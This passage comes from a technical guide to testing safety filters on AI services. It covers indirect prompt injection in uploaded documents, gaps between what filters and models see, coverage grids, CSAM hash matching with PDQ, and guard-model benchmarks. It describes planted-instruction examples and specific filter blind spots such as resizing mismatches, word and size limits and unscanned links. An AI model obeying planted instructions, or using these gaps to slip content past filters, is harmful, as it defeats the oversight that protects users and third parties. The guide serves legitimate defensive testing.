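The current limit is enough for about 87 such pages, and Google Cloud applies it to text extracted from files as well as to typed prompts. Since September 2025, there has also been a separate file size limit of 4 MB. Model Armor skips larger files, even if they have only a few pages of text. Scanned documents are the most likely to exceed this limit, because 40 pages stored as 150 KB images total 6 MB.

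### Instructions planted in a document

A file can also contain text addressed to the model. For example, a job applicant might add a line to their CV telling any AI system that reads it to recommend them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction comes from someone other than the user.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a set of checks in its Azure cloud, treats direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, separately from indirect attacks, in which the attacker is a third party whose content has ended up in the prompt. The two need different checks because the same words can be innocent or hostile depending on who wrote them. One of Microsoft's examples is a document containing an instruction to announce on the company blog that its security has been breached. This is an ordinary request if the head of communications types it, but if it appears in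 an email that an employee has asked the model to summarise, an outsider may be trying to take control.

The filter can apply this distinction only if it can identify which words came from the document. Applications often build a prompt by pasting the document's text after the user's question, which may produce one continuous string. Microsoft therefore requires developers to put markers before and after the document, and its check for indirect attacks works only on the text between them. Developers must also replace certain characters, such as line breaks and accented letters, with standard codes so that Microsoft's safety system can parse the document correctly.

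A missing marker is hard to notice because Azure's checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm examine the latest user message with or without markers. If a developer pastes an unmarked document into that message, the logs will still show sensible verdicts from these checks, but the check for planted instructions will have no document to examine. Amazon's check for prompt attacks also works only if the developer has tagged the input.

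Testers can detect this by sending the same instruction inside a marked document, inside an unmarked one, and as the user's own request. The check should flag the first and pass the third. If it flags the marked document but passes the unmarked one, coverage depends on the markers, and any code that adds a document to a prompt has to insert them. If it passes all three, the check either isn't running or doesn't recognise that instruction. If it flags the user's own request, it will interfere with legitimate work.

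This check also has length limits. According to Microsoft's overview from about 2024, it accepts up to five documents at a time, with a combined total of 10,000 characters, or just over three pages of the manual. If an application submits only the beginning of the manual, the check will miss an instruction on page 4, however obvious it is.

### Giving the filter and the model the same content

Even if a filter examines every upload, it may not examine what the model receives. In its documentation for the vision version of Llama Guard 3, which accepts images, unlike the text-only version in the earlier experiment, Meta advises developers to give the guard model images with the same resolution and aspect ratio as those they send to the main Llama 3.2 model. Meta doesn't explain why, but two programs can turn one file into different pictures in several ways.

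Resizing is the most common reason a filter misses text that the main model can read. Most vision models shrink large images before processing them, but by different amounts. On a scanned page 3,508 pixels high, the letters might be about 42 pixels tall. If the main model works with a version 1,500 pixels high, the letters are 18 pixels tall and easy to read. If the filter works with a version 500 pixels high, they are 6 pixels tall and barely legible. The filter's log will still record a verdict for the page.

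Phone photographs often contain a tag recording which way up the picture should be, and software that ignores it may show the image sideways. Transparent areas may turn white in one program and black in another. Two PDF readers may draw the same page with different fonts, or one may show comments and form entries that the other leaves out. Microsoft's check uses the first frame of an animated image, while the main model might receive a later frame or several frames.

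An extra safeguard can also create a mismatch. Prompt Shields' optional spotlighting feature converts a document's text into Base64 encoding so that the model treats it as less trustworthy than the user's request. A filter that runs after this step receives the encoded text. Model Armor doesn't decode Base64, so an operator who combined the two products would have to run Model Armor first. Base64 also makes text about a third longer, and Microsoft warns that spotlighting can push a large document over the input size limit.

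The remedy is to convert each upload once and pass the result to both the filter and the model. For the boiler request, the service would produce 41 upright images of a fixed size, in a format that both accept, along with one copy of the extracted text. Both would receive exactly these images and this text, and neither would receive the original PDF. Converting uploads first also means the filter has fewer formats to handle, because a BMP, a TIFF and a scanned page all become the same kind of PNG.

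Sharing one conversion between the filter and the model has drawbacks. Everything has to fit within the stricter of the two sets of limits, so the model may get a less detailed image than it could use. The operator also gives up the provider's own handling of PDFs. If the service is built on someone else's model, the operator controls the content only until it is sent. The provider and the filter may each resize the images again, in ways that neither company publishes. An outside operator's best option is probably to choose a size small enough that neither needs to shrink it further.

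To test whether the filter and the model receive the same content, the pipeline can log a checksum of what each one receives. A checksum is a short code computed from data that, unlike a perceptual hash, changes completely if any part of the data changes. The software should compute it from the decoded pixels, because two files can store the same picture in different ways. Matching checksums show that the filter and the model received the same image. If the checksums differ, logging the width and height, the number of pages and frames, and the number of characters of text will usually show why. Logging these values also avoids keeping copies of users' files.

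Amazon's guardrail can report how many images it covered in each request and how many the request contained, as defined in AWS's *GuardrailImageCoverage*. AWS provides the same two counts for characters of text. An operator can set an alarm for any request in which the two counts differ.

Equal numbers are weaker evidence, because the total counts only what reached the guardrail. If the application submits the boiler photograph but not the 40 page images, the report will show one image out of one. The operator has to compare the total with a count made when the upload arrived. AWS also doesn't specify whether an image still counts as covered if it contained more than 100 words.

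### Building a coverage grid

Published limits are a good starting point, but they describe only the provider's filter. A coverage test measures the service built around that filter. It is easiest to plan as a grid with three dimensions: the upload's format, the category of harm, and the route by which the upload enters.

Routes need the most thought, because the same file can get different treatment on each. A service should test at least five.

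- **App.** A user uploads the file through the website or phone app, which is normally the route the developers had in mind when they set up the filter.
- **API.** Another company's software sends the file directly. The settings may differ from the app's, as the differences between Model Armor's integrations show.
- **Link.** The request contains a web address or the ID of a stored file. LiteLLM, another gateway, warns that in this case the contents never pass through its software, so Model Armor can't scan them.
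- **Earlier turn.** The file is already part of the conversation. An Azure image check in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, screens only the latest user message by default. An earlier picture will normally have had its check when it was new, but perhaps not if the user has imported the conversation or began it before the operator switched the filter on.
- **Tool result.** An agent receives the file from a program it has called. Microsoft's checks at this point are in preview and work only for agents. Microsoft also lets an agent's guardrail completely replace that of the underlying model, so a developer who gives an agent a new guardrail without tool checks leaves tool results unexamined, whatever the model's own settings are.

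For each cell of the grid, the tester sends two files through the real route: one that the filter should obviously catch, and a harmless one in the same format. The tester then checks the filter's verdicts in its logs. If the filter catches the first file and passes the second, the cell is covered. If it catches both, it may be rejecting the format without examining the content. If it passes both, it either misclassified the first file or never examined it. To help tell which, the tester sends the same content by the simplest route, as a plain JPEG in the app. If the filter catches it there, the original format or route almost certainly caused the miss.

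This is close to a filter-level test, but the file has to enter as a user's upload would, because sending it straight to the filter would skip the steps that might lose it. A dummy program can replace the main model.

The files in the first group don't need to be very harmful. A violent still from a war film is enough to test the violence category. For text, the operator can set the filter to block a made-up word and put that word in a document. This shows whether the text reached the filter, but not whether the hate classifier ran on it. Child sexual abuse material must never be part of such a test, and OpenAI tells developers not to send even suspected material to its general moderation model.

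The grid below describes an invented service, with four formats, three categories of harm and three routes. The service checks app uploads with an image classifier, which covers violence but not hate, and uses text recognition to look for planted instructions. It passes links straight to the model. It checks the text of tool results but doesn't separate documents from the rest. Each cell lists the harms the filter caught, then the share of all uploaded material that arrives in that form.

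| Format | App | Link | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG photograph | Violence, instructions (59%) | None (4%) | None (6%) |
| Text in a PDF | Violence, hate, instructions (12%) | None (2%) | Violence, hate (6%) |
| Picture in a PDF | None (5%) | None (1%) | None (2%) |
| Later frame of an animated image | None (1%) | None (1%) | None (1%) |

The filter covers 7 of the 36 combinations of three harms and 12 positions, or 19%. This low coverage matters less than it might because most material arrives as photographs in the app, where the filter does reasonably well. The next table shows coverage by share of material and the resulting overall recall, assuming that the filter catches 90% of the violations it examines and that violations arrive in the same proportions as everything else.

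| Harm | Combinations covered | Share of material covered (*k*) | Overall recall (*kr*) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violence | 3 of 12 | 77% | 69% |
| Hate | 2 of 12 | 18% | 16% |
| Planted instructions | 2 of 12 | 71% | 64% |

The filter covers an average of about 55% of material across the three harms, but it doesn't check hateful pictures at all. Coverage by category is therefore more useful than one figure for the whole service.

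The two ways of counting also suggest different repairs. Adding hate to the image classifier would fill just one combination but raise hate coverage from 18% to 77%. Downloading linked files and running the same checks on them as on app uploads would fill five combinations but add at most 6 percentage points for each harm. The first repair is much better for ordinary traffic, but the last column's assumption of ordinary traffic fails for people who want to avoid the filter. They look for a combination that works and then use it repeatedly, so a gap with almost no traffic today may still be worth closing.

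Each numerical limit needs its own test, in which the tester places a known item just inside the limit and then just outside it.

| Documented limit | Just inside | Just outside |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: 20 images per request | Known image is the last of 20 | Known image is the last of 21 |
| Amazon: first 100 words in an image | Known phrase at words 91–100 | Known phrase at words 101–110 |
| Microsoft: 1,000 characters in an image | Phrase ends at character 990 | Phrase starts at character 1,010 |
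| Microsoft: first frame | Known picture in frame 1 | Known picture in frame 2 |
| Model Armor: 4 MB per file | 3.9 MB | 4.3 MB |
| Model Armor: 65,536 tokens | Phrase on page 85 of a long manual | Phrase on page 90 |

The file-size tests leave a margin because "4 MB" can mean 4,000,000 bytes or 4,194,304. An error message in LiteLLM's documentation gives the larger figure for Model Armor. It may also be unclear whether a 4 MB limit applies to the file itself or to its Base64 encoding in the request. If it applies to the encoding, a file of just over 3 MB will exceed it.

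A limit on the filter creates a gap only if the model accepts something larger. On Amazon's service, the documented maximum for an image in a message to the model is 3.75 MB and the guardrail's is 4 MB, so an image too large for the filter is also too large for the model. The 100-word limit does create a gap, because the model can read the rest of the page.

Testers should also put the same known text on different pages of a document, even where no limit is documented. If the filter catches it on page 1 of a 100-page file but not on page 100, about seven more uploads will locate the cut-off, because each one can halve the remaining range. If the filter misses the text on one page in the middle but catches it on the pages before and after, the problem is probably with that page, such as failed text extraction.

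Testing six formats, OpenAI's 13 categories and five routes in full takes 390 combinations, or 780 uploads with the harmless files included. Amazon's image check handles 25 images a second, so preparing suitable files takes much longer than running them. Testers can start with one obviously harmful file in each format on each route, which makes 30 pairs. If the filter misses a file because it never arrived, the other 12 categories can wait until the route is fixed. The remaining pairs still need all 13 categories, because a filter may check a file for one kind of harm and not another, as the invented service does with hate.

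## Matching uploads against known illegal images

To catch most kinds of harmful image, an input filter has to judge what a picture shows. If someone has already identified an image as illegal, the filter only has to look for the upload's hash in a list of hashes of known illegal images. The service never has to hold the images themselves.

A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256 or MD5, is a kind of checksum that changes completely if one bit of the file changes, so two matching hashes almost certainly come from identical files. A filter that relies on these hashes misses any copy that someone has resaved. McKeown and Buchanan (2023) note in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques* that new encoding settings alone give a media file completely different contents. A perceptual hash tolerates such changes because it depends on the picture's visible structure. A Facebook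 diagram in Hypha's *Similarity at scale* places perceptual hashes between exact hashes, which are faster and stricter, and machine learning, which finds more but needs more computing power.

### From a picture to 256 bits

McKeown and Buchanan call Microsoft's PhotoDNA the de facto standard for finding CSAM, but they couldn't test it because it isn't freely available. Facebook, now Meta, published an open alternative called PDQ in 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) describes how the company hashes the terrorist propaganda it removes and shares the hashes with other firms. Platforms match CSAM the same way.

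pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the documentation for an independent version of PDQ, sets out five steps:

1. The software shrinks the image to at most 512 × 512 pixels.
2. It converts the colours to shades of grey, which leaves one brightness value per pixel.
3. It blurs the picture and reduces it to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail.
4. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which measures how strongly the brightness follows each of a set of wave patterns. It keeps 256 of these measurements, a 16 × 16 block covering the broad patterns.
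5. It finds the median of the 256 numbers. Numbers above the median become 1 and the rest become 0.

If *f*(*x*, *y*) is the brightness of the pixel in column *x* and row *y*, the strength of one wave pattern is, apart from a constant factor,

*c*(*u*, *v*) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *f*(*x*, *y*) cos(π(2*x* + 1)*u*/128) cos(π(2*y* + 1)*v*/128),

where *x* and *y* run from 0 to 63. Larger values of *u* and *v* correspond to finer ripples. Compression mostly disturbs the fine ripples, which PDQ has already thrown away. The median makes the code resistant to changes in brightness too. Making every pixel 10% brighter multiplies all 256 numbers by 1.1, including the median, so no bit changes unless some pixels reach pure white.

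PDQ also gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100, based on how much the brightness varies across the 64 × 64 version. A photo of a blank wall has almost no structure to encode, so the bits in its hash are close to arbitrary. Meta recommends discarding hashes with a score of 49 or below. An operator should log these discards, because the filter hasn't checked those images against the list.

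The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions at which their bits differ. For example, 10110010 and 10010110 differ in the third and sixth positions, so their distance is 2. PDQ distances run from 0 to 256, and Meta recommends treating two images as a match at 31 or less. An upload whose code differs from a listed code in 18 bits would therefore be a match. If the nearest listed code differed in 34 bits, the upload would pass, even if a person could see at once that the two images were the same photograph.

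### Where to set the threshold

McKeown and Buchanan measured PDQ distances on a million Flickr photographs. They compared each photograph with 50 others chosen at random, and compared altered copies of 250,000 photographs with the originals. The table shows some of their results, converted into bits.

| Pair of images | Average distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original and heavily compressed copy | 2.4 | 2.3 |
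| Original and copy enlarged by half | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| Original and 96-pixel Windows thumbnail | 18.5 | 7.2 |
| Two unrelated photographs | 128.0 | 8.2 |

These three kinds of copy usually fall within the 31-bit threshold, but each kind had exceptions, including one compressed copy that was 114 bits from its original. Some other simple edits moved most copies well past the threshold while leaving the picture easy to recognise. PDQ software can partly compensate by returning codes for all eight rotations and reflections of an image, which helps when a phone photograph is uploaded sideways. But searching for all eight also gives each upload eight chances to match an unrelated image by accident.

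A looser threshold would catch more altered copies, at the price of more false matches. For unrelated pictures, a simple model treats each bit as a coin toss, which gives

P(distance ≤ *t*) = 2<sup>−256</sup> × Σ<sub>*k*=0…*t*</sub> C(256, *k*),

where C(256, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* bits differ. The next table applies this model to a billion harmless uploads and a list of 10 million hashes, which makes 10<sup>16</sup> comparisons. The column for missed thumbnails assumes that their distances follow a bell curve.

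| Threshold | Thumbnails missed | False matches if bits were coin tosses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | About two-thirds | Practically none |
| 31 | About 4% | Practically none |
| 64 | Almost none | A few |
| 80 | Almost none | Roughly 10 million |

On this model, an operator could double the threshold to about 60 without adding false matches. But real photographs are less random than coin tosses because many share a layout, such as a bright sky above a dark foreground or a face in the middle. McKeown and Buchanan also compared unrelated pictures within each of seven altered sets, making 12.5 million comparisons per set. The closest pair in each set was between 52 and 76 bits apart, compared with about 86 under the coin-toss model. The two lowest figures came from sets in which every picture had the same border or the same watermark, so screenshots from one app might come similarly close. If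 one in 12.5 million unrelated pairs matched at a threshold of 64, more than half of all uploads would match something on a list of 10 million, though a single pair is a shaky basis for that projection.

McKeown and Buchanan conclude that PDQ can scale up "without concern for accidental matches". Their data support this less strongly than the wording suggests, because their main test made 50 million comparisons, the number needed to check just five uploads against a list of 10 million. The closest pair in that test was only 10 bits apart. It was probably two versions of one photograph, since the researchers had removed only bit-for-bit identical files, but the paper doesn't confirm this. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, treats neither false matches nor misses as negligible in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022).

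Even a very low error rate produces many false matches on a large service. If one harmless upload in 10 million matches by mistake, a service that receives 2 billion harmless uploads will wrongly match about 200, and each false match could put an innocent person under suspicion. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million, a tester has to run about 30 million harmless images against the real list without a match. This test is lawful because none of the images the tester uploads is illegal.

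### What a list contains

NCMEC runs several schemes for sharing hashes. The Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* describes them as voluntary exchanges of *suspected* CSAM hashes, from reporting hotlines to platforms and between platforms. ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)*, a guide to Meta's open-source matching software, calls a match with a verified database a strong and reliable signal. Lists differ in how carefully someone checked each entry, so a pipeline should record which list produced each match, and reviewers should know whether anyone has confirmed the listed image.

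A wrong entry can cause the same false accusation on every platform that uses the list. On ThreatExchange, Meta's system for sharing such signals, a company can mark an entry as a false positive or give it an expiry date, according to Facebook's *ThreatExchange FAQ*. Either change helps only if each recipient's software picks it up. Facebook's *Goals and non-goals*, a design document for the matching software in ROOST's guide, sets targets of under a day to fetch and index new hashes from outside sources, and under 10 minutes to start matching a new hash or stop matching a disabled one. Since these are only targets, an operator still has to measure the delays in its own installation.

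Because matching detects only listed images, a new photograph passes until someone finds it, confirms what it shows and adds its hash to the list. The design document lists replaying earlier traffic as a possible extension, which would let a platform find images uploaded before their hashes were added. A service that didn't want to keep users' pictures could store only their hashes and rerun the search on those.

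AI image generators make this weakness worse because each generated picture is new. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* cites data from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds such material online, showing more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated abuse content in the first half of 2025, up 14% on a year earlier. Only a classifier or a person can catch a generated image until it has circulated and been added to a list, after which matching works on it as well as on any other image.

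Matching may also miss altered copies of listed videos. The system in ROOST's guide uses PDQ for images but MD5 for video, and MD5 matches only exact copies.

### What the companies match and report

Hash matching accounted for 84% of Anthropic's reports in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists hash matching among the company's safeguards. Google Cloud's Model Armor applies a CSAM filter by default, and customers can't turn it off, but the product's overview doesn't specify whether the filter compares hashes. The overview defines the category as content that "contains references to" such material, which could describe a text classifier.

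OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the company's totals for the first half of 2026. The earlier figures come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a short summary of an Ars Technica article.

| January to June | OpenAI's reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

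Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports rose 79-fold and the number of pieces of content 23-fold. Reports grew faster because the average report covered more than three pieces of content in 2024 and only one in 2025, so part of the increase reflects how OpenAI grouped its findings. OpenAI also says that it may send several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that its total includes supplemental reports.

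In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent about eight times as many reports as Anthropic. The count depends on how many people use a service, how many images they upload and what the company treats as reportable, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's filters are better. OpenAI's figures cover requests for abuse material as well as uploads, and its transparency page doesn't separate hash matches from other detections.

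Calculating recall requires the number of violating uploads that each company missed. Neither company publishes that number, and matching can't reveal it. Suppose one service receives 11,000 illegal images and reports 10,000, while another receives 200,000 and reports 50,000. The second service reports five times as many images, but its recall is only 25%, compared with 91% for the first. A rising number of reports can therefore mean a better filter, more abuse, more users or a change in reporting procedures.

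### Testing without illegal images

Developers can't lawfully collect CSAM as ordinary test data, even to test a filter meant to block it, so they can't measure recall by simply uploading a few thousand known illegal images and counting the matches.

OpenAI bars known and suspected CSAM from its general moderation model and reserves its separate classifier for approved organisations. The ban affects both the order of a pipeline's steps and its tests. A service that uses the general model should run hash matching first, and any image that matches should go no further.

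Hash matching is easier to test lawfully than a classifier because PDQ responds only to patterns of brightness. A thumbnail of a holiday photograph therefore tests much the same behaviour as a thumbnail of an illegal image. But listed images may be older, darker or more heavily compressed than Flickr photographs, and PDQ may handle them differently.

Testers can check the hashing code by running harmless images with known PDQ hashes through it and comparing the results. The documentation for a Go version of PDQ includes such a test, with Meta's reference images and their correct hashes. The test is worth repeating after any change to the software, because some versions of PDQ resize images and others leave that to the developer. One Go version shrinks the image itself, whereas pkg.go.dev's *gopdq* (2026) tells developers to shrink it to 512 × 512 pixels or less beforehand. A developer who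 switched from the first to the second without adding that step would get no warning that the hashes might be wrong.

Testing the search requires no pictures. A tester can fill a list with 10 million random 256-bit codes, copy one, flip a chosen number of bits in the copy and search for it. The software should report a match after 31 flips but not after 32. Real photographs are poorly suited to checking this boundary because PDQ normally gives every code 128 ones and 128 zeros, so two codes differ by an even number of bits. The tester should also submit an empty code, which a failed hashing step might produce. If the list contains an empty code, every such failure will register as a match.

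Testing the boundary matters because fast search software doesn't compare the upload with every code on the list. One method splits each code into 16 words of 16 bits. If two codes differ in at most 31 bits, at least one word must differ in no more than one bit, since two differences in every word would make 32. The software can therefore look up each of the upload's 16 words, along with the 16 variants of each word that differ by one bit. That takes 272 lookups, which produce about 41,500 candidates from a list of 10 million, assuming that the codes are evenly spread. The guarantee holds only up to 31 bits, so if an operator raised the threshold to 40 without changing the search, the software would miss some matches without warning. A slow search that compares every pair can provide the correct answers for this test.

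**Testing matches in the service.** The next test uses a harmless image whose hash the operator has put on a private list. ROOST's guide allows for such custom lists, whereas matching against NCMEC's list requires credentials. The image should have plenty of detail, because PDQ may discard a plain test card for low quality. The tester uploads the original, a compressed copy, a thumbnail and an unrelated picture through the app. The service should catch the first three and pass the fourth. Putting the same image on page 23 of the boiler manual would show whether the pipeline extracts pages before it matches them.

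This test can succeed even if the real list is missing, out of date or only partly loaded, because the test image is on a different list. The operator therefore also needs to compare the number of loaded hashes with the number the provider supplied, and check the date of the last update. A list provider could include the hash of a harmless image in its real list. A match would confirm that this entry had reached the filter, though not that every other entry had. The operator could later use the same image as a seeded test file in live operation.

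Some tests still require real illegal images, such as measuring how well PDQ handles the alterations found in offenders' collections. Organizations with lawful access to these images can run such tests. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), for example, tested Facebook's image and video hashes on case data from current investigations, using alterations that investigators commonly encounter. Such an organization could also run an operator's hashing and matching software on its own computers and return only the number of hits and misses, so that the operator never handled an image.

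Anyone planning such a test has to check whether their authorisation in each country involved covers holding the files, sending them to a cloud service and testing an input filter. Permission to test whether a model *generates* illegal images wouldn't by itself allow a tester to upload existing ones to a filter.

Facebook's design document describes a trial for platforms joining a hash-sharing scheme. The platform downloads the whole list, runs a sample of real uploads against it for a week and sends the matches to human reviewers. The document suggests that 4.6 million uploads are enough to detect a harm that occurs once in a million. A sample of that size would contain 4.6 cases on average, so the chance of seeing none is e<sup>−4.6</sup>, or about 1%. The document gives the required speed as 0.13 images a second, which must be a mistake, because 4.6 million in a week is 7.6 a second. The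 trial measures how many matches are correct, but not how many listed images were missed. Any correct match is a real case, so the reporting route has to work before the trial begins.

Even when the filter matches an image correctly, the service can fail to get a usable report to NCMEC, which reviews reports and passes them to law enforcement. According to OpenAI, a report may contain the illegal content and information about the child and the user responsible. The operator can test this stage with a dummy receiver that accepts the same messages as the real one and issues receipts. After the test image on page 23 matches, the receiver should get a single report with the right account, the right upload time and the image from page 23 rather than the whole manual. The tester then makes the receiver unavailable for an hour and checks that the service keeps the report and sends it only once when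 the connection returns. Every message in these tests needs a test label, and the software should refuse to send labelled messages to NCMEC's live system.

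## Classifiers for images that no one has seen before

A hash list can't identify an image that nobody has catalogued, so the filter has to assess the image's content. It can use a fixed classifier, which learns a set of categories in training and returns a score for each. Alternatively, it can use a guard model, which receives the image, a written policy and often the user's text, and returns a verdict under that policy.

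### Built-in categories and written policies

In a typical fixed classifier, a large component converts the picture into several hundred numbers that summarise its content, and a much smaller one turns those numbers into scores. Developers often borrow the larger component from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and train only the smaller one. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested five fixed classifiers, four of them built on CLIP. Two of the five covered only sexual content. Microsoft's classifier, with its four categories and four severity levels, is also of this kind.

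Adding a category to a fixed classifier takes new training images, but the operator of a guard model can add one by editing its written policy. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a Google guard model that comes with policies on sexually explicit, violent and dangerous images. The model also accepts an operator's own policies, though Google didn't specifically train it for other kinds of harm. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a smaller guard model that takes its policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image is safe to show to a minor.

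*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, describes a family of guard models that can check an image against a policy rule by rule, marking each rule as broken, not broken or not applicable. If the operator hasn't written a rule covering a harm, such as fraud, the verdict may be "safe" however bad the image is.

Guard models also tend to keep applying the rules they learned in training after the operator has changed them. The SingGuard team tested this by adding and deleting rules, so that the same content could be allowed under one policy and forbidden under another. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, gave the right verdict 65% of the time, and SingGuard in its slowest mode did so 74% of the time.

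### From an image to a verdict

Suppose a user uploads a still from a war film, and the filter is ShieldGemma 2. The software sends the image, the text of the violence policy, and an instruction to begin the answer with "Yes" if the image violates the policy or "No" if it doesn't. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word it might write next. The filter uses the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", *p*<sub>Y</sub> and *p*<sub>N</sub>, to calculate

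score = (*p*<sub>Y</sub><sup>1/*T*</sup> + *α*) / (*p*<sub>Y</sub><sup>1/*T*</sup> + *p*<sub>N</sub><sup>1/*T*</sup> + 2*α*).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.56 and "No" 0.14, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.80 when *T* is 1 and *α* is 0. Raising *T* to 2 lowers the score to 0.67, and raising *α* to 0.1 while keeping *T* at 1 lowers it to 0.73. Both changes pull scores towards 0.5. With a threshold of 0.75, the original settings would block the film still and either change would let it through, so a developer who changes *T* or *α* has to choose the threshold again.

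ShieldGemma 2 scores an image against one policy at a time, so checking the boiler photograph and the 40 pages of its manual against all three default policies takes 123 scores. Google recommends caching the work that is the same for every policy, including the image processing.

The chance that an image scoring 0.80 violates the policy depends on how common violations are in the content being filtered. Mistral describes Shieldstral's scores as calibrated, which normally means that about 80% of the items scoring 0.80 are violations, but this can be true only for a particular mix of content. Suppose a developer calibrated a filter on a set in which half the images were violations. A score of 0.80 would then be four times as common among violations as among harmless images. If only 2% of a service's uploads are violations, the odds that an upload scoring 0.80 is a violation are 4 × 2 to 98,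 or a chance of about 8%.

When a classifier reports severity levels, the operator chooses the lowest level to flag. Microsoft's table labels the "low" threshold the least restrictive and "high" the most restrictive. This looks like a mistake, because according to the same table, "low" flags everything of low severity or worse, while "high" flags only the most severe content. Uploading one mildly violent picture under each setting would show which setting is stricter.

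### A cheap check first, a slower one if needed

A staged pipeline runs a fast check on every image and sends only the doubtful ones to a slower model. In the KidsNanny system, the fast stage combines an image classifier with an object detector. The slow stage extracts any text from the image and passes it, along with the names of the detected objects, to a language model with 7 billion parameters. That model is quick mainly because it never receives the image itself.

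The developers tested both versions on the 1,054 images in UnsafeBench's sexual category. The counts below follow from the percentages in *KidsNanny*.

| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 80.27% | 81.40% |
| Violating images caught, of 683 | 608 | 610 |
| Harmless images wrongly flagged, of 371 | 133 | 123 |
| Time per image | 11.7 ms | 120 ms |

The slow stage therefore improved the total by a net 12 verdicts, with about ten times the delay. It may have corrected 12 errors and introduced none, or corrected 60 and introduced 48, and the second result could easily be chance. The paper doesn't report these counts or a significance test. The developers also evaluated their own proprietary system, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

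The slow stage should be more useful for images whose harm lies in their text. On 44 such images, the full system caught all 25 violations, compared with 21 for ShieldGemma 2, but it flagged 8 of the 19 harmless ones. With only 25 violations in the test, its true recall could be as low as 86%.

If a share *q* of images goes to the slow stage, the average delay is roughly 11.7 + 108*q* milliseconds, or 23 ms when *q* is one in ten. KidsNanny sends every image that contains text to the slow stage, so a service that receives mostly screenshots would save little time. The system also has to check every image for text before it can skip the slow stage, and it isn't clear whether the 11.7 ms includes this check.

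The slow model can't recover anything the fast check has passed as clearly safe. If the fast check blocks a share *b* of violations outright and sends a share *e* on to a slow model with recall *r*, then

overall recall = *b* + *er*.

With *b* at 50%, *e* at 40% and *r* at 95%, overall recall is 88%. A perfect slow model would raise it only to 90%, because the other 10% never reach it. Lowering the score at which the fast check marks an image as doubtful would raise recall more, but would also increase the average delay.

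A single guard model can also work in stages. SingGuard's hybrid mode first produces "safe" or "unsafe" and stops if the probability of that word, relative to the other, is above a set level. Otherwise it continues with written reasoning and a final verdict. During training, the developers found that the reasoning could justify the model's first word even when that word was wrong. They therefore excluded the first word from the last stage of the larger models' training and rewarded the final answer. As in any staged design, a confident mistake at the first stage still goes uncorrected.

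In *SAFEVISION*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) instead let the operator choose whether their guard model returns a label alone, for speed, or a label with an explanation. They report 92.0% and 91.3% accuracy on two test sets of their own, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o on both. The larger set deserves some caution because they kept an image only if four other models all agreed on its category, which removes many of the difficult cases. They also used one of those four as a base model for SafeVision. People labelled the 2,863 images in the smaller set, so its figure is more convincing. The paper gives the speed as under 100 ms per image in one place and about 300 ms in another.

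*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from NVIDIA that accepts text, one image and a custom policy. Turning on the model's written reasoning helped people inspect its verdicts but didn't consistently make them more accurate. Without reasoning, the model takes 76 ms for an image with text, which is faster than KidsNanny's full pipeline, though the two teams used different tests and possibly different hardware.

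### What the published scores measure

Most comparisons of filters use F1, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

Here *TP* is the number of violations caught, *FP* the number of harmless images wrongly caught, and *FN* the number of violations missed. The invented filter from the beginning caught 18 of 20 violations and 49 of 980 harmless uploads, so its F1 is 36/87, or 0.41. With the same recall and false positive rate, its F1 on 500 violations and 500 harmless images would be 0.92. F1, like precision, depends heavily on the mix of images in the test.

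The SingGuard team compared its models with 12 others by F1 score on six sets of images without accompanying text. The table shows some of the results, starting with the average over all six sets.

| Model | Average | UnsafeBench | Hateful memes | Weapons | Violence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SingGuard-4B | 0.914 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.903 | 0.852 |
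| LLaVAShield | 0.829 | 0.609 | 0.846 | 0.884 | 1.000 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | 0.811 | 0.543 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.877 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 0.779 | 0.496 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.895 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.708 | 0.532 | 0.821 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.660 | 0.485 | 0.674 | 0.663 | 0.672 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.470 | 0.432 | 0.650 | 0.0025 | 0.188 |

SingGuard-4B has the highest average score, and GuardReasoner-VL has the highest among the earlier open models, at 0.857. Ant Group's researchers, who developed SingGuard, ran this comparison. SingGuard's training data included UnsafeBench's training images, though not its test images, so it had been trained on material similar to the test. Even so, GuardReasoner-VL did better on UnsafeBench and on hateful memes. Several models scored a perfect 1.000 on violence, which suggests that the violence set is too easy to show differences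 between good filters and very good ones.

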